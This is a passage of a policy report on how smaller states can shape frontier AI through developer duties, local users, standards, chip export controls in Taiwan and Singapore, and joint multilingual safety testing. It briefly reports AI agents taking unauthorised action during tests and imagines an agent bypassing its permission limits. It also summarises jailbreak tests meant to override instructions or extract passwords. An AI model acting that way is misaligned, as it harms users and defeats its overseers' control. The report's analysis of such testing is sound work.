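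In South Korea, Article 32 requires developers whose models exceed a threshold of training computation to ensure safety, which Schwab and colleagues describe as a duty to assess and manage risks. In their sample, only South Korea and the EU base a developer's duties on a property of the model itself. South Korean law does not appear to require these developers to pass a particular evaluation or submit to outside testing.

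The duty covers few models. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. South Korea's threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's stricter duties but not South Korea's.

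The fines are also small, at no more than about $20,000, although Park notes that the ministry can order a company to correct a violation or suspend its service. Still, the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check that they comply before they launch a product there. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative to deal with the government on their behalf, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

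In 2025, before South Korea's AI rules took effect, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the government not to require outside certification or verification. Park writes that officials considered the group's views carefully because they had to think about trade, the country's military ally and access to the best American technology. Smaller governments have the same concerns and less bargaining power.

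### When a foreign developer would comply

A developer that faces a new duty abroad can comply, ignore the law or leave the market. Complying makes financial sense only if it costs less than both the penalty the developer expects for ignoring the law and the profit it would lose by leaving.

As an invented example, suppose a developer earns $3 million a year in a small country. Filing incident reports would cost it $200,000 a year, and letting local officials test each new model would cost $5 million. If the only penalty were a $20,000 fine, the developer would save money by ignoring both duties. A $1 million fine would make the reports worth filing, as long as the government could collect it. But no fine would make the testing worthwhile, because the developer would lose less by leaving the country.

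Collecting the fine may be difficult. A developer with no office or bank account in the country has nothing there for a court to seize, and courts in its home country often refuse to enforce another state's fines. The government could instead order internet providers to block the service. A block is a more serious threat to the developer, but it would also hurt the hospitals and companies that use the model. Blocking Anthropic would be especially awkward for Rwanda, whose own software teams use the company's tools.

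Technology companies sometimes withdraw services from a country over its laws. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for users to keep their data out of training. That year Meta also removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law. Both countries are rich and have tens of millions of people. Rwanda or Kazakhstan would have less reason to expect a company to come back, although the Italian case shows that a company may prefer making small changes to staying away for long.

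A developer can also comply without making its model safer. Christoph (2026), as reported by Schwab and colleagues, argues that AI rules differ from data protection rules in this respect. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. With AI, a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and add risk assessments and disclosures only where a government requires them. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because rules on their most serious risks might eventually require changes to the model itself.

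Some models may never enter a deployer state's market, because developers can keep them for internal use. If a developer lost control of such a model, it could harm people in any country, but a law that applies when a company offers a product would not cover it. Testing can also cause incidents before release. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests.

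Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. A government can ban local companies from offering the model, and the developer can stop distributing it, but neither can recall the copies. The developer may not know who is using the model, so it cannot report everything that goes wrong.

### A demand for incident reports

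Incident reporting is a good test of how much a small state can achieve, because reporting costs a developer far less than redesigning a model. Suppose Kenya required foreign developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A payments company in Nairobi uses an AI agent built on an American model. After the developer updates the model, the agent bypasses a limit on its permissions and stops transfers across the country for a day. Kenyan officials want to know whether this has happened elsewhere and whether the developer has fixed it.

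An incident-reporting law in these countries would need to specify who receives the report, what event triggers it, when it is due and what happens if the developer does not file it. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on incident reporting, but only three set both a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Two are in EU law, and the third applies to Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, they found no binding rule in force that requires AI developers to report serious incidents.

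Even with a complete law, Kenya would depend on the developer's honesty. The developer might first hear about a failure from its customer, and would then decide whether the model or the customer's own software had caused it. Kenyan officials would struggle to check that judgment without access to the model and its records. They would also learn little about failures elsewhere unless the law required reports of foreign incidents too, which a developer would be much more likely to resist.

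### Leicht's case for governing use

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026), argues that countries in Kenya's position should not spend their effort on such demands. He thinks frontier development will stay under American and Chinese control, and that other countries would gain more by preparing for AI's effects at home. Leicht writes mainly for people who work on AI safety, but his argument also applies to governments.

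Leicht's main reason is political. European officials could once build up technology rules before heads of government paid much attention. AI is now a strategic issue, and the American government watches closely for foreign rules that burden its companies. If a rule caused a developer serious trouble, Leicht expects the developer would ask Washington for help. The trade agreements that Malaysia and Cambodia signed in 2025 make this plausible, since both include promises about the treatment of American digital services.

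He also thinks that attempts to control development use up the time of the few people who understand AI, and can make safety advocates look as if they care more about a global cause than about their own country. He would rather these people work on defences against misuse, on protecting the economy if AI moves income from local workers to foreign companies, and on preventing conflicts over the technology. With Dean Ball, he has argued that these countries can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies (Leicht and Ball, 2026, *The Race Worth Winning*).

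In the Nairobi example, the central bank would make sure payments could continue without the agent. It could require a manual backup and regular practice in using it. This would work whatever model the company used, including one with published weights, and would not need the developer's cooperation. It is probably the best first use of a small government's money.

But the central bank could not use a backup to predict the next failure. Leicht's political objection is also weaker for incident reports than for costly rules. Developers of the largest models already have to report some incidents to the EU, and a 2025 California law requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state. Sending Kenya a copy would take little extra work, so a developer would have less reason to ask Washington to intervene. Confidentiality might be a bigger obstacle, because these reports can describe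 weaknesses that an attacker could use.

Preparation at home also offers only limited protection against the worst frontier risks. A country can keep its payments running after a local failure much more easily than it can protect itself from a pandemic started abroad with a model's help. Leicht would reply that a small country cannot prevent this by regulating the developer either. If so, part of the risk remains whichever policy the country chooses.

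Most governments in the study already act much as he recommends. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the great majority of these governments' rules concern how organisations buy, deploy and use AI. One expert they interviewed said such a rule had worked in Chile, where the consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. According to the expert, companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. However, labelling a chatbot is much easier than controlling a dangerous capability.

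### Replies from countries with less influence

Some of Leicht's critics think he gives up on influence too early. In a forum comment, Oladimeji argues that countries like Nigeria have almost no part in decisions about AI governance, so their first problem is getting a say before others write the rules. This is a fair objection to advice that assumes a government already has experts and contacts to redirect, but it does not show that having a say would change what a developer does.

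A Forethought essay proposes that middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can and use it to influence the most advanced AI, so that it would refuse to help the United States or China take power from other countries. Another reply, *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that allied countries pool their control over parts of the AI supply chain and demand access to frontier models in return. Both plans need leverage that Kenya and Rwanda do not have. Taiwan has it through its chips, but Leicht thinks a country that used such leverage to halt AI development would ruin its own economy.

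Leicht does not want these countries to remain customers forever. In an interview with Reed, he suggested that a group of allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, which is more than six times Rwanda's annual output. A small country could join such a project but would have little control over it, so it would still struggle to influence a distant developer, though a friendlier one.

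### Enforcing rules on local users

Hacker and colleagues agree that a single small state will struggle to control foreign developers, but they are more optimistic about what it can do through local users. Building a product on an existing model costs far less than training one, so they expect many companies to do it. These companies have staff and property in the country, and the government can punish them without help from abroad. Their competitors have a reason to report violations. Companies that use AI also benefit from safer models and from sharing liability with the developer, so they may support rules for companies further up the supply chain.

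In Nairobi, the central bank would put the reporting duty on the payments company, which it already supervises. It could also forbid the company to use a model unless the developer promised to give notice of updates and share information about known failures. The developer would then have to accept its customer's terms or lose the sale.

Schwab and colleagues found examples of this approach. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Its guidance is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Japan's procurement guideline requires suppliers to repeat checks after a major model update. In their sample, 15 of the 21 provisions for financial services are soft law from a body with powers to enforce it, a much higher share than for AI rules in general.

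The approach works less well where one local company dominates. Hacker and colleagues say that governments should first prevent concentration among the companies that deploy AI, but small economies often have concentrated markets already. In Kenya, M-Pesa handles most mobile payments, so its competitors can do little to discipline it, and the government could hardly suspend it. A small payments company would have the opposite problem, since an American developer might refuse its contract terms.

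Duties that a government adds to an existing system can also miss new kinds of failure. If the central bank's rules require a report only when a service stops or someone steals money, a company need not report that its AI agent got around a limit and was caught in time. That near miss might be the best warning of a more serious loss of control. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses anywhere in their sample.

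### Votes on technical standards

Hacker and colleagues propose that deployer states work together in technical standards bodies to address risks that local users cannot control. These bodies write detailed instructions for testing products or documenting their risks. They usually give each national member one vote, and their discussions are technical, so a small country may have more influence there than by passing a law for companies abroad. A standard can also gain legal force later. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

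Kenya could propose a common format for incident reports. The format might require the developer to name the model version, describe the failure and say whether it had seen the same failure in other countries. If enough governments and large customers adopted the format, a developer would find it easier to prepare one report for all of them, and Kenya would get a more useful report than it could have demanded alone.

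A reporting format does not oblige anyone to send a report, and a vote on a standard is of little use to a country without people who can take part in the committee's work. Standards committees work for years, and large companies can pay engineers to attend every meeting. A country that sends one official to the final vote will have missed the drafting. Membership rules also limit where countries can vote. Taiwan is not a member of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so it has no vote there despite its importance to the industry. Kenya is a member of ISO but cannot vote in the European bodies that write standards for the AI Act.

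Results so far are limited. According to Schwab and colleagues, no European standard for general-purpose models yet gives developers the presumption of compliance. Only two of the 144 public bodies named in the documents they studied were standards bodies, which suggests that few governments have made standards central to their AI policy. Hacker and colleagues give no example of a small state that changed a frontier developer's practice in this way. Their proposal is plausible for the long term but would not have helped with an incident this year.

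### Can the EU's code change models everywhere?

A small state may also benefit from rules it did not write. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, explains how developers can meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models that carry systemic risks, including loss of control and help with biological or chemical weapons.

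According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda (2025) argues that the code sets a worldwide minimum for the companies that have signed it. Its safety measures apply to the model and not to each product built on it. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons would have to spend more to maintain a less restricted version for Africa, so people in Nairobi would benefit from the European rules without any Kenyan law. Switzerland may already rely on a similar effect, since an expert who reviewed its entry in the study attributed its lack of AI rules to the reach of the EU act.

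This is the most promising of the indirect routes. It is compatible with Christoph's argument about documents, because Christoph also thinks frontier models may be the exception. Even Leicht calls the safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool", though he doubts the EU could enforce it against a developer backed by Washington.

How far the protection spreads depends on whether the developer trains it into the model or adds it separately. A refusal trained into the model applies wherever the model is used. A filter that checks requests before they reach the model is separate software, which the developer could switch off outside Europe. The developer has good reason to leave it on, since a weapon made with the model's help in Kenya would damage the company's reputation everywhere. The code also binds only its signatories, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. The study reports arguments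 from Iradukunda and Christoph, but no test from either of whether any developer changed a model because of the code.

If the developer corrected its model after the payments failure in Nairobi to satisfy European officials, its Kenyan customers would probably get the correction too. But under the code, the incident report would go to the EU's AI Office in Brussels, which does not have to pass it on. The code also requires the developer to tell the office about a near miss only if the developer has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds.

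Iradukunda suggests a way for countries outside the EU to use the AI Office's powers. A government could keep its own database of serious incidents, sort them by the code's categories of harm, and share them with the office, which can demand information from a developer, evaluate the model and restrict its sale in the EU. Kenya could collect the reports from local companies, over which it has authority, and would not need a law on foreign developers. But it would depend on an office that Iradukunda considers under-resourced for its existing work.

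## Chip export controls in Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan makes most of the chips on which frontier developers train their models, whereas Kenya has almost nothing these companies need. Anyone can copy a trained model over the internet, but training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, easy to count and available from very few factories. Taiwan's AI Basic Act gives officials no direct power over a developer in California, but a customs officer in Taipei can stop a shipment of servers the same day.

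Singapore has a weaker position in the same trade. Companies there buy and sell these chips and forward them to other countries, but do not make them.

### From a design in California to a data centre

Taiwan has "the vast majority of the world's AI chip manufacturing", according to the Taipei Times article *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), and is home to many of the companies that build the chips into servers. More exact figures are hard to trust. The often-quoted 92 percent comes from a 2021 American industry report and describes 2019 factory capacity for all of the most advanced processors, not only those for AI. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's chips, has since started production in Arizona.

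A government could intervene at several points in the production and use of an AI chip such as the B300, one of Nvidia's recent models. Nvidia designs the chip in California. TSMC prints its circuits onto silicon wafers, then joins the processor to memory chips, mostly from South Korea, in a step called advanced packaging. Another company, such as Compal or Asus, fits several of the packages into a server. A data centre links hundreds or thousands of servers, and its customers may use them from another continent.

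| Step | Usual place | What Taiwan could do | What Singapore could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fabrication | Mostly Taiwan | Forbid TSMC to fill an order | Nothing |
| Packaging | Mostly Taiwan | Refuse an export permit | Nothing |
| Server assembly | Taiwan and Taiwanese-owned factories abroad | Refuse an export permit, or put pressure on the parent company | Nothing |
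| Sale | Anywhere | Prosecute a dishonest seller in Taiwan | Prosecute a dishonest buyer or seller in Singapore |
| Transit | Often a third country | Inspect goods before they leave | Inspect goods that pass through |
| Remote use | The data centre's country | Regulate data centres in Taiwan | Regulate data centres in Singapore |

Taiwan's position is strongest in fabrication and packaging, because customers have no equal alternative to TSMC. Server assembly is much easier to move, and Taiwanese companies already do some of it in Mexico and the United States.

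### What Taiwan controls now

Taiwan keeps a list of strategic high-tech goods that need an export permit and a separate list of foreign organisations that Taiwanese companies need government permission to do business with. In June 2025 it added Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to the second list.

A list of restricted buyers does little to stop one that uses another name. In June 2026, selling an AI server to an unlisted Chinese company without permission was still not a crime in Taiwan, although it broke American rules. Taipei Times explains that prosecutors had to find another offence, such as falsifying documents, so they could pursue fewer cases. Taiwan made its first known detentions of suspected chip smugglers only in May 2026.

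That investigation led to charges against nine people in August, including an Nvidia manager and two people from the server maker Super Micro. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that the group got 74 servers with B300 chips into China: 50 through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly. Another 56 never left Taiwan. Some defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan, and some created fake websites to make buyers look genuine.

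The case also shows the limits of relying on companies to check their customers. Nvidia's staff were supposed to visit any client that bought more than eight of these servers. The Nvidia manager could have stopped the sale, but prosecutors call the manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips.

In October 2026 Taiwan's government announced that it would add AI servers and the newest chips to its list of controlled goods. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* (Tom's Hardware). A single B300 server costs several times that fine, so the prison sentence is the main deterrent. Prosecutors would need to prove only that the goods left without a permit, whereas they now have to prove that someone forged a document.

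The change was not complete by early December. *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the economy ministry was still studying wider controls and discussing them with companies. The ministry had also held 18 sessions during the year to remind businesses to check their buyers.

Taiwan separately limits where TSMC may use its newest manufacturing processes. In 2025 officials described the policy as "N-2", meaning the company's foreign factories must stay two generations behind its best factories at home. At the end of that year TSMC was making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan and 4-nanometre chips in Arizona. The rule keeps foreign customers dependent on Taiwan, but it does not restrict who may buy the chips or how they may use them.

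### The American rule that Taiwan promised to match

The planned controls follow an American law called the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to make it. TSMC would need an American licence to deliver the chip, even though it would never enter the United States, because TSMC uses American machines and software. TSMC has a strong reason to obey, because Washington could cut off its supply of both.

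Washington can pressure a company that depends on American suppliers much more easily than it can arrest a freight agent in the port of Keelung. Such an arrest requires Taiwan's police and courts, which enforce Taiwan's laws. In November 2026 the economy ministry therefore planned to align local regulations with the American rule (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*).

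Taiwan can control what leaves its own ports without claiming authority over foreign goods. For most exports, aligning with US controls would mean requiring permits for the same chips and destinations. Fuller alignment could also cover servers that Taiwanese companies assemble abroad, but this would be harder to enforce.

The promise to align is part of the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Taiwan and the United States signed on 12 February 2026. The Global Taiwan Institute (2026) notes that the agreement goes further than the export controls Taiwan already had. Taiwan also accepted catch-all controls, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S.–Taiwan reciprocal trade agreement signed* (2026). These require a permit even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows of a dangerous use or user.

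In return, the United States capped its tariffs on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent and promised Taiwan's chips the most favourable treatment under its national security tariffs, as Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan signs trade deal with U.S. to cut tariffs, open markets* (2026) reports. A related deal in January committed Taiwanese companies to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, partly in chip production, according to Thompson Hine (2026).

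Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, acknowledged that "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones" because of the commitments in the agreement. Taiwan has its own reasons to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces, but Washington strongly influenced the timing and design of the new controls.

Taiwan could still decide some of the details itself. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports a Taiwan-based researcher's proposal that Taiwan review the organisations the United States listed before 2022 and fill gaps in its own list, without automatically adopting every American listing. Officials would get practice in judging evidence, although the American rule might still apply to a company they left off the list.

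### Chips that reach Singapore only on paper

Nvidia recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72 percent more than the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026). But in February 2025 one of Singapore's trade ministers told parliament that products physically delivered to the country made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

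The gap between the goods invoiced in Singapore and the goods shipped there does not in itself suggest smuggling. A multinational company can handle all its Asian purchases through a Singapore office and have the servers sent straight from Taiwan to Japan or Texas. But Singapore's customs officers never see most of the invoiced goods. The government can question a company in Singapore about a sale, but it cannot inspect goods that are shipped elsewhere.

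Some servers that passed through Singapore led to a large fraud case. Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025, after an anonymous tip-off prompted an investigation. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that Dell and Super Micro servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia.

Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia Group, a Singapore technology business, falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of their servers. As in Taiwan's case, the alleged crime is the lie, not the export, so the charge would not apply if the supplier knew where its servers were going.

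The case grew in July 2026, when prosecutors charged four companies, and police seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, allegedly used more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds to buy property (Alkhatib, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). In November prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe (Tan, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, 2026). The charges concern 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026).

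No verdict had been reported by mid-November 2026, 21 months after the first charges. The seizures and the number of charges show that Singapore takes the case seriously, but not that it can stop diversion, because the servers had already left and the investigation depended on an informant.

### The American rule on overseas data centres

Instead of smuggling chips into China, a Chinese company can rent them from a data centre in Malaysia, send its data over the internet and train a model there. On 19 November 2026 the United States brought in a rule to close this route. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

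The details below come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

- **Remote access:** A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Subsidiaries of such companies count too.
- **Existing customers:** Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
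- **Five destinations:** Advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
- **Chip factories:** When a designer without American approval orders an advanced chip, a company like TSMC must presume that the chip is a restricted one for data centres. The rule leaves fewer ways to prove otherwise.

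The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance". To find a chip's score, a company multiplies its speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

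The threshold is about 95 servers of eight chips each, or fewer servers with newer chips. It applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the chips over several buildings that work as one.

The rule treats companies in Singapore differently according to who owns them. An American cloud company can import chips for its data centre there without a licence, while a local competitor needs one. Singapore's government was reviewing the rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). The rule is already in force, but the government, like any company or member of the public, can send Washington comments on it until 19 January 2027.

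The effects came within days. By 26 November, Dell and Super Micro had told customers in four Southeast Asian markets that they could not ship orders with Nvidia chips during compliance reviews. In early December, Nvidia disclosed that it was re-evaluating some shipments in Taiwan, and the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had asked server makers there to pause deliveries. Asus and Compal said their operations were normal. If the report is right, a request from an American company interrupted Taiwan's exports while Taiwan's ministry was still studying its controls.

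### How much a shortage of chips slows a developer

A simple calculation shows why controls can matter. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which South Korea's safety duties can begin, and each H100 contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With 20,000 chips, the training would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

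The table applies the same assumptions to smaller supplies. It assumes eight chips in each server, treats the Singapore servers as H100 machines, and counts one B300 as 2.5 H100s. The charges do not establish any of these assumptions, or that the servers went to a single developer.

| Supply | Equivalent in H100s | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Full cluster | 20,000 | 145 days |
| Half the cluster | 10,000 | 289 days |
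| The 917 servers in the Singapore charges | 7,336 | 13 months |
| The 74 servers that reached China from Taiwan | 1,480 | 5 years |
| The American threshold for remote access | 758 | 10 years |

The servers in the Taiwanese case could not have supported a frontier training run on their own, but they could have been used for smaller experiments or to run a finished model. The servers in the Singapore case might have been enough for a frontier training run. The American threshold is low enough to prevent a Chinese developer from training a frontier model in one overseas data centre without a licence, provided the operator knows who its customers are.

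Actual delays are likely to be shorter than the table suggests, because a developer would already have other computers and could use Chinese chips, buy older American ones legally, find a more efficient method or rent from an operator that ignores the rule. The calculation supports the claim that controls slow some developers, but how much depends on how many alternatives each one has.

Slowing a developer also does not make its model safer. If controls keep a company further from the frontier, others may have more time to prepare for what its models can do. But a company with few chips might use fewer of them for safety tests. The controls target China, while many of the most capable models come from American developers, which can buy as many chips as they can afford.

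BIS says its rule protects American technology and national security, while Taiwan's ministry cites illegal shipments, the trade agreement and its Trade Act. Neither has made chip sales conditional on the buyer testing its models for dangerous capabilities. The November rule also cancelled an American control on exporting the weights of some AI models, which was part of a regulation the government had stopped enforcing in 2025. If Taiwan copies the current American rules exactly, its controls will cover the hardware but not the models.

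### What safety conditions would cost Taiwan

Taiwan could in theory go further. It could allow server exports to a large data centre only if every frontier developer using the centre let outside specialists test whether its next model could help with biological weapons.

The condition would have to pass through several contracts, because TSMC sells to Nvidia, which sells to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company, which rents to the developer. Nvidia's site visits show that a supplier can impose conditions on distant customers, but a visitor can only confirm where the servers are. To learn which model someone trained on them, Taiwan would need records from the cloud company or the developer.

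Stopping chip exports would have little effect on chips already in use. A developer that refused to comply could keep running its current models and train new ones on its existing computers. It would feel the loss gradually, as competitors installed newer chips. If all American developers refused, Taiwan would have to stop a large part of its most valuable trade.

The trade agreement also creates a legal obstacle. According to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Chinese Taipei signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Taiwan may not require American companies in its territory to provide technology, source code or proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business, with an exception for regulatory and judicial authorities. Requiring a company to hand over a model's weights would probably conflict with this promise. Requiring a short report of test results would be easier to defend,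 but American officials could still object to it as a trade barrier.

Their objection would carry weight because Taiwan has much to lose. The United States could still raise tariffs on Taiwan's chips under national security law. It is also Taiwan's main supplier of weapons and its most important protection against an attack from China. Problems at an American company can hurt Taiwan too. Its main stock index fell 5.1 percent on the first trading day after Nvidia disclosed its review of shipments, though the same filing also revealed a board investigation and a delayed quarterly report, so the fall can't be attributed to export controls alone.

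Taiwan would pay most of these costs, but the benefit of safer models would be shared with the whole world, and Taiwan has only about 0.3 percent of the world's population. A government in that position has little reason to act alone, even if it believes the risk is serious.

A threat to cut off chips would also weaken over time, because it would give American customers another reason to buy from factories outside Taiwan, which Taiwanese companies have already promised to help build. The N-2 policy slows this shift for the most advanced chips, but a developer facing a complete cut-off would accept chips two generations old.

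### What Taiwan can still ask for

The closest thing to a test of Taiwan's willingness to withhold chips came in 2025, when it restricted exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its de facto embassy, then reversed the decision two days later. The foreign minister said Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors but would have to respond if others harmed its interests. If Taiwan would not keep up a restriction against a minor customer, American developers have little reason to fear that it would impose one on them.

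Taiwan will not cut off its chip customers, but it can still bargain with its help in enforcing export controls. The United States needs Taiwanese prosecutors to arrest smugglers, customs officers to inspect crates and companies to hand over sales records. Taiwan has already exchanged some of this cooperation for lower tariffs. It could also have asked for information about frontier models, such as early warning of a dangerous capability that might affect its power grid.

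That bargain is harder to strike now, because Taiwan has already promised to align its controls. It still has some choice over how quickly it writes the rules, how widely it applies them to factories abroad and how many investigators it assigns. Washington might give a modest amount of safety information in return for faster help, since this would be a much smaller concession than changing how American companies train their models. Taiwan would have to ask before it finished the new controls.

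Singapore has less to offer. Its police can help trace buyers, and it could require local data centres to report very large training runs. Singapore already decides how many new data centres to allow and sets energy standards for them, so a reporting condition would not need an entirely new system. But land and power are scarce there, and a developer that didn't want to report could rent from a data centre across the border in Malaysia.

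## Joint safety testing and coalitions of small states

Singapore has little power over chips, but a government can test a model if it has a few specialists, some computers and permission to use the model. Small states can also vote together and pool their diplomats. Neither approach requires a large market, but each reduces the risks of frontier AI only if a developer or a more powerful government changes what it does in response.

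### Singapore's AI Safety Institute

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test AI models and study their risks. Singapore chose Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre as its institute on 22 May 2024, according to the university's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre does the technical research, while IMDA, the agency that wrote the framework for AI agents, sets policy and deals with other governments.

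The centre has a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022, before the Singapore AI Safety Institute existed. The grant also supports work on data sharing and is meant to help train 100 researchers. The institute's account of its work gives no separate budget or staff count, so it is unclear how much of the money goes to testing AI.

The institute focuses on AI agents and testing in many languages. Multilingual testing is a sensible choice for a small institute because a developer in California may employ few people who can judge whether an answer in Malay is dangerous.

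The weakness of joint testing is access to unreleased models, which an institute has to test if it is to find a dangerous capability before the public can use it. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that Singapore signed an agreement with Microsoft in June 2026 to exchange methods for testing frontier models. In October it signed one with Anthropic, which promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models. But Koh (2026) reports in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that Anthropic's head of policy for the region said Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models.

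Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. The company may listen to a major investor when it would not listen to an ordinary customer, but the investment also gives Singapore an interest in the success of a company whose models its institute evaluates.

Beyond technical exchanges, Singapore and several other countries had approached frontier developers about transparency and early warning of threats, a senior minister said in October, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). Anthropic replied that it would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could, which lets the company decide when to share it.

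### The international network

Singapore's institute belongs to a network that governments founded in November 2024. The UK AI Security Institute lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made the UK its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025) report in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that the change reflected a new focus. The members' joint work had already been mostly about how to measure models. The network cannot require a developer to hand over a model or delay its release.

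### One joint test in ten languages

Singapore led the network's second joint exercise, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. It tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, and whether another AI model can judge the answers reliably. Every member of the network except the United States took part.

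The institutes tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. Both models have published weights, so the institutes could test them without the developers' permission. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English test had 699 prompts, but the institutes translated only some of them for certain languages.

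| Type of harm | Prompts | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | Resist attempts to override its instructions or extract a password |
| Privacy | 148 | Avoid helping anyone disclose sensitive personal information |
| Intellectual property | 100 | Avoid encouraging plagiarism or piracy |
| Violent crime | 100 | Avoid encouraging or enabling violence |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | Avoid enabling offences such as money laundering |

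Singapore's staff used the Moonshot toolkit to run the prompts through both models, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People at the participating institutes then judged the answers in languages they knew. Where the two judgments differed, the human one counted. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing setup affected the results.

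On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in languages other than English, but both models stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of their English results in every language.

The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. In Kiswahili, the gap between the two models reached 31 percentage points for some types of harm, so a Kenyan company's choice of model could matter a lot. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

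The automated judge was too unreliable to use alone. It disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. Often a model began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a professional. The automated judge accepted the answer because it included cautions, but the human reviewer rejected it because it still helped the user. A small institute therefore needs many people to test in many languages.

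Most of the exercise's results came from a single run, few people checked each language, and some translated questions did not make sense locally. Canada's reviewers, who handled Cantonese, found that a question about violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

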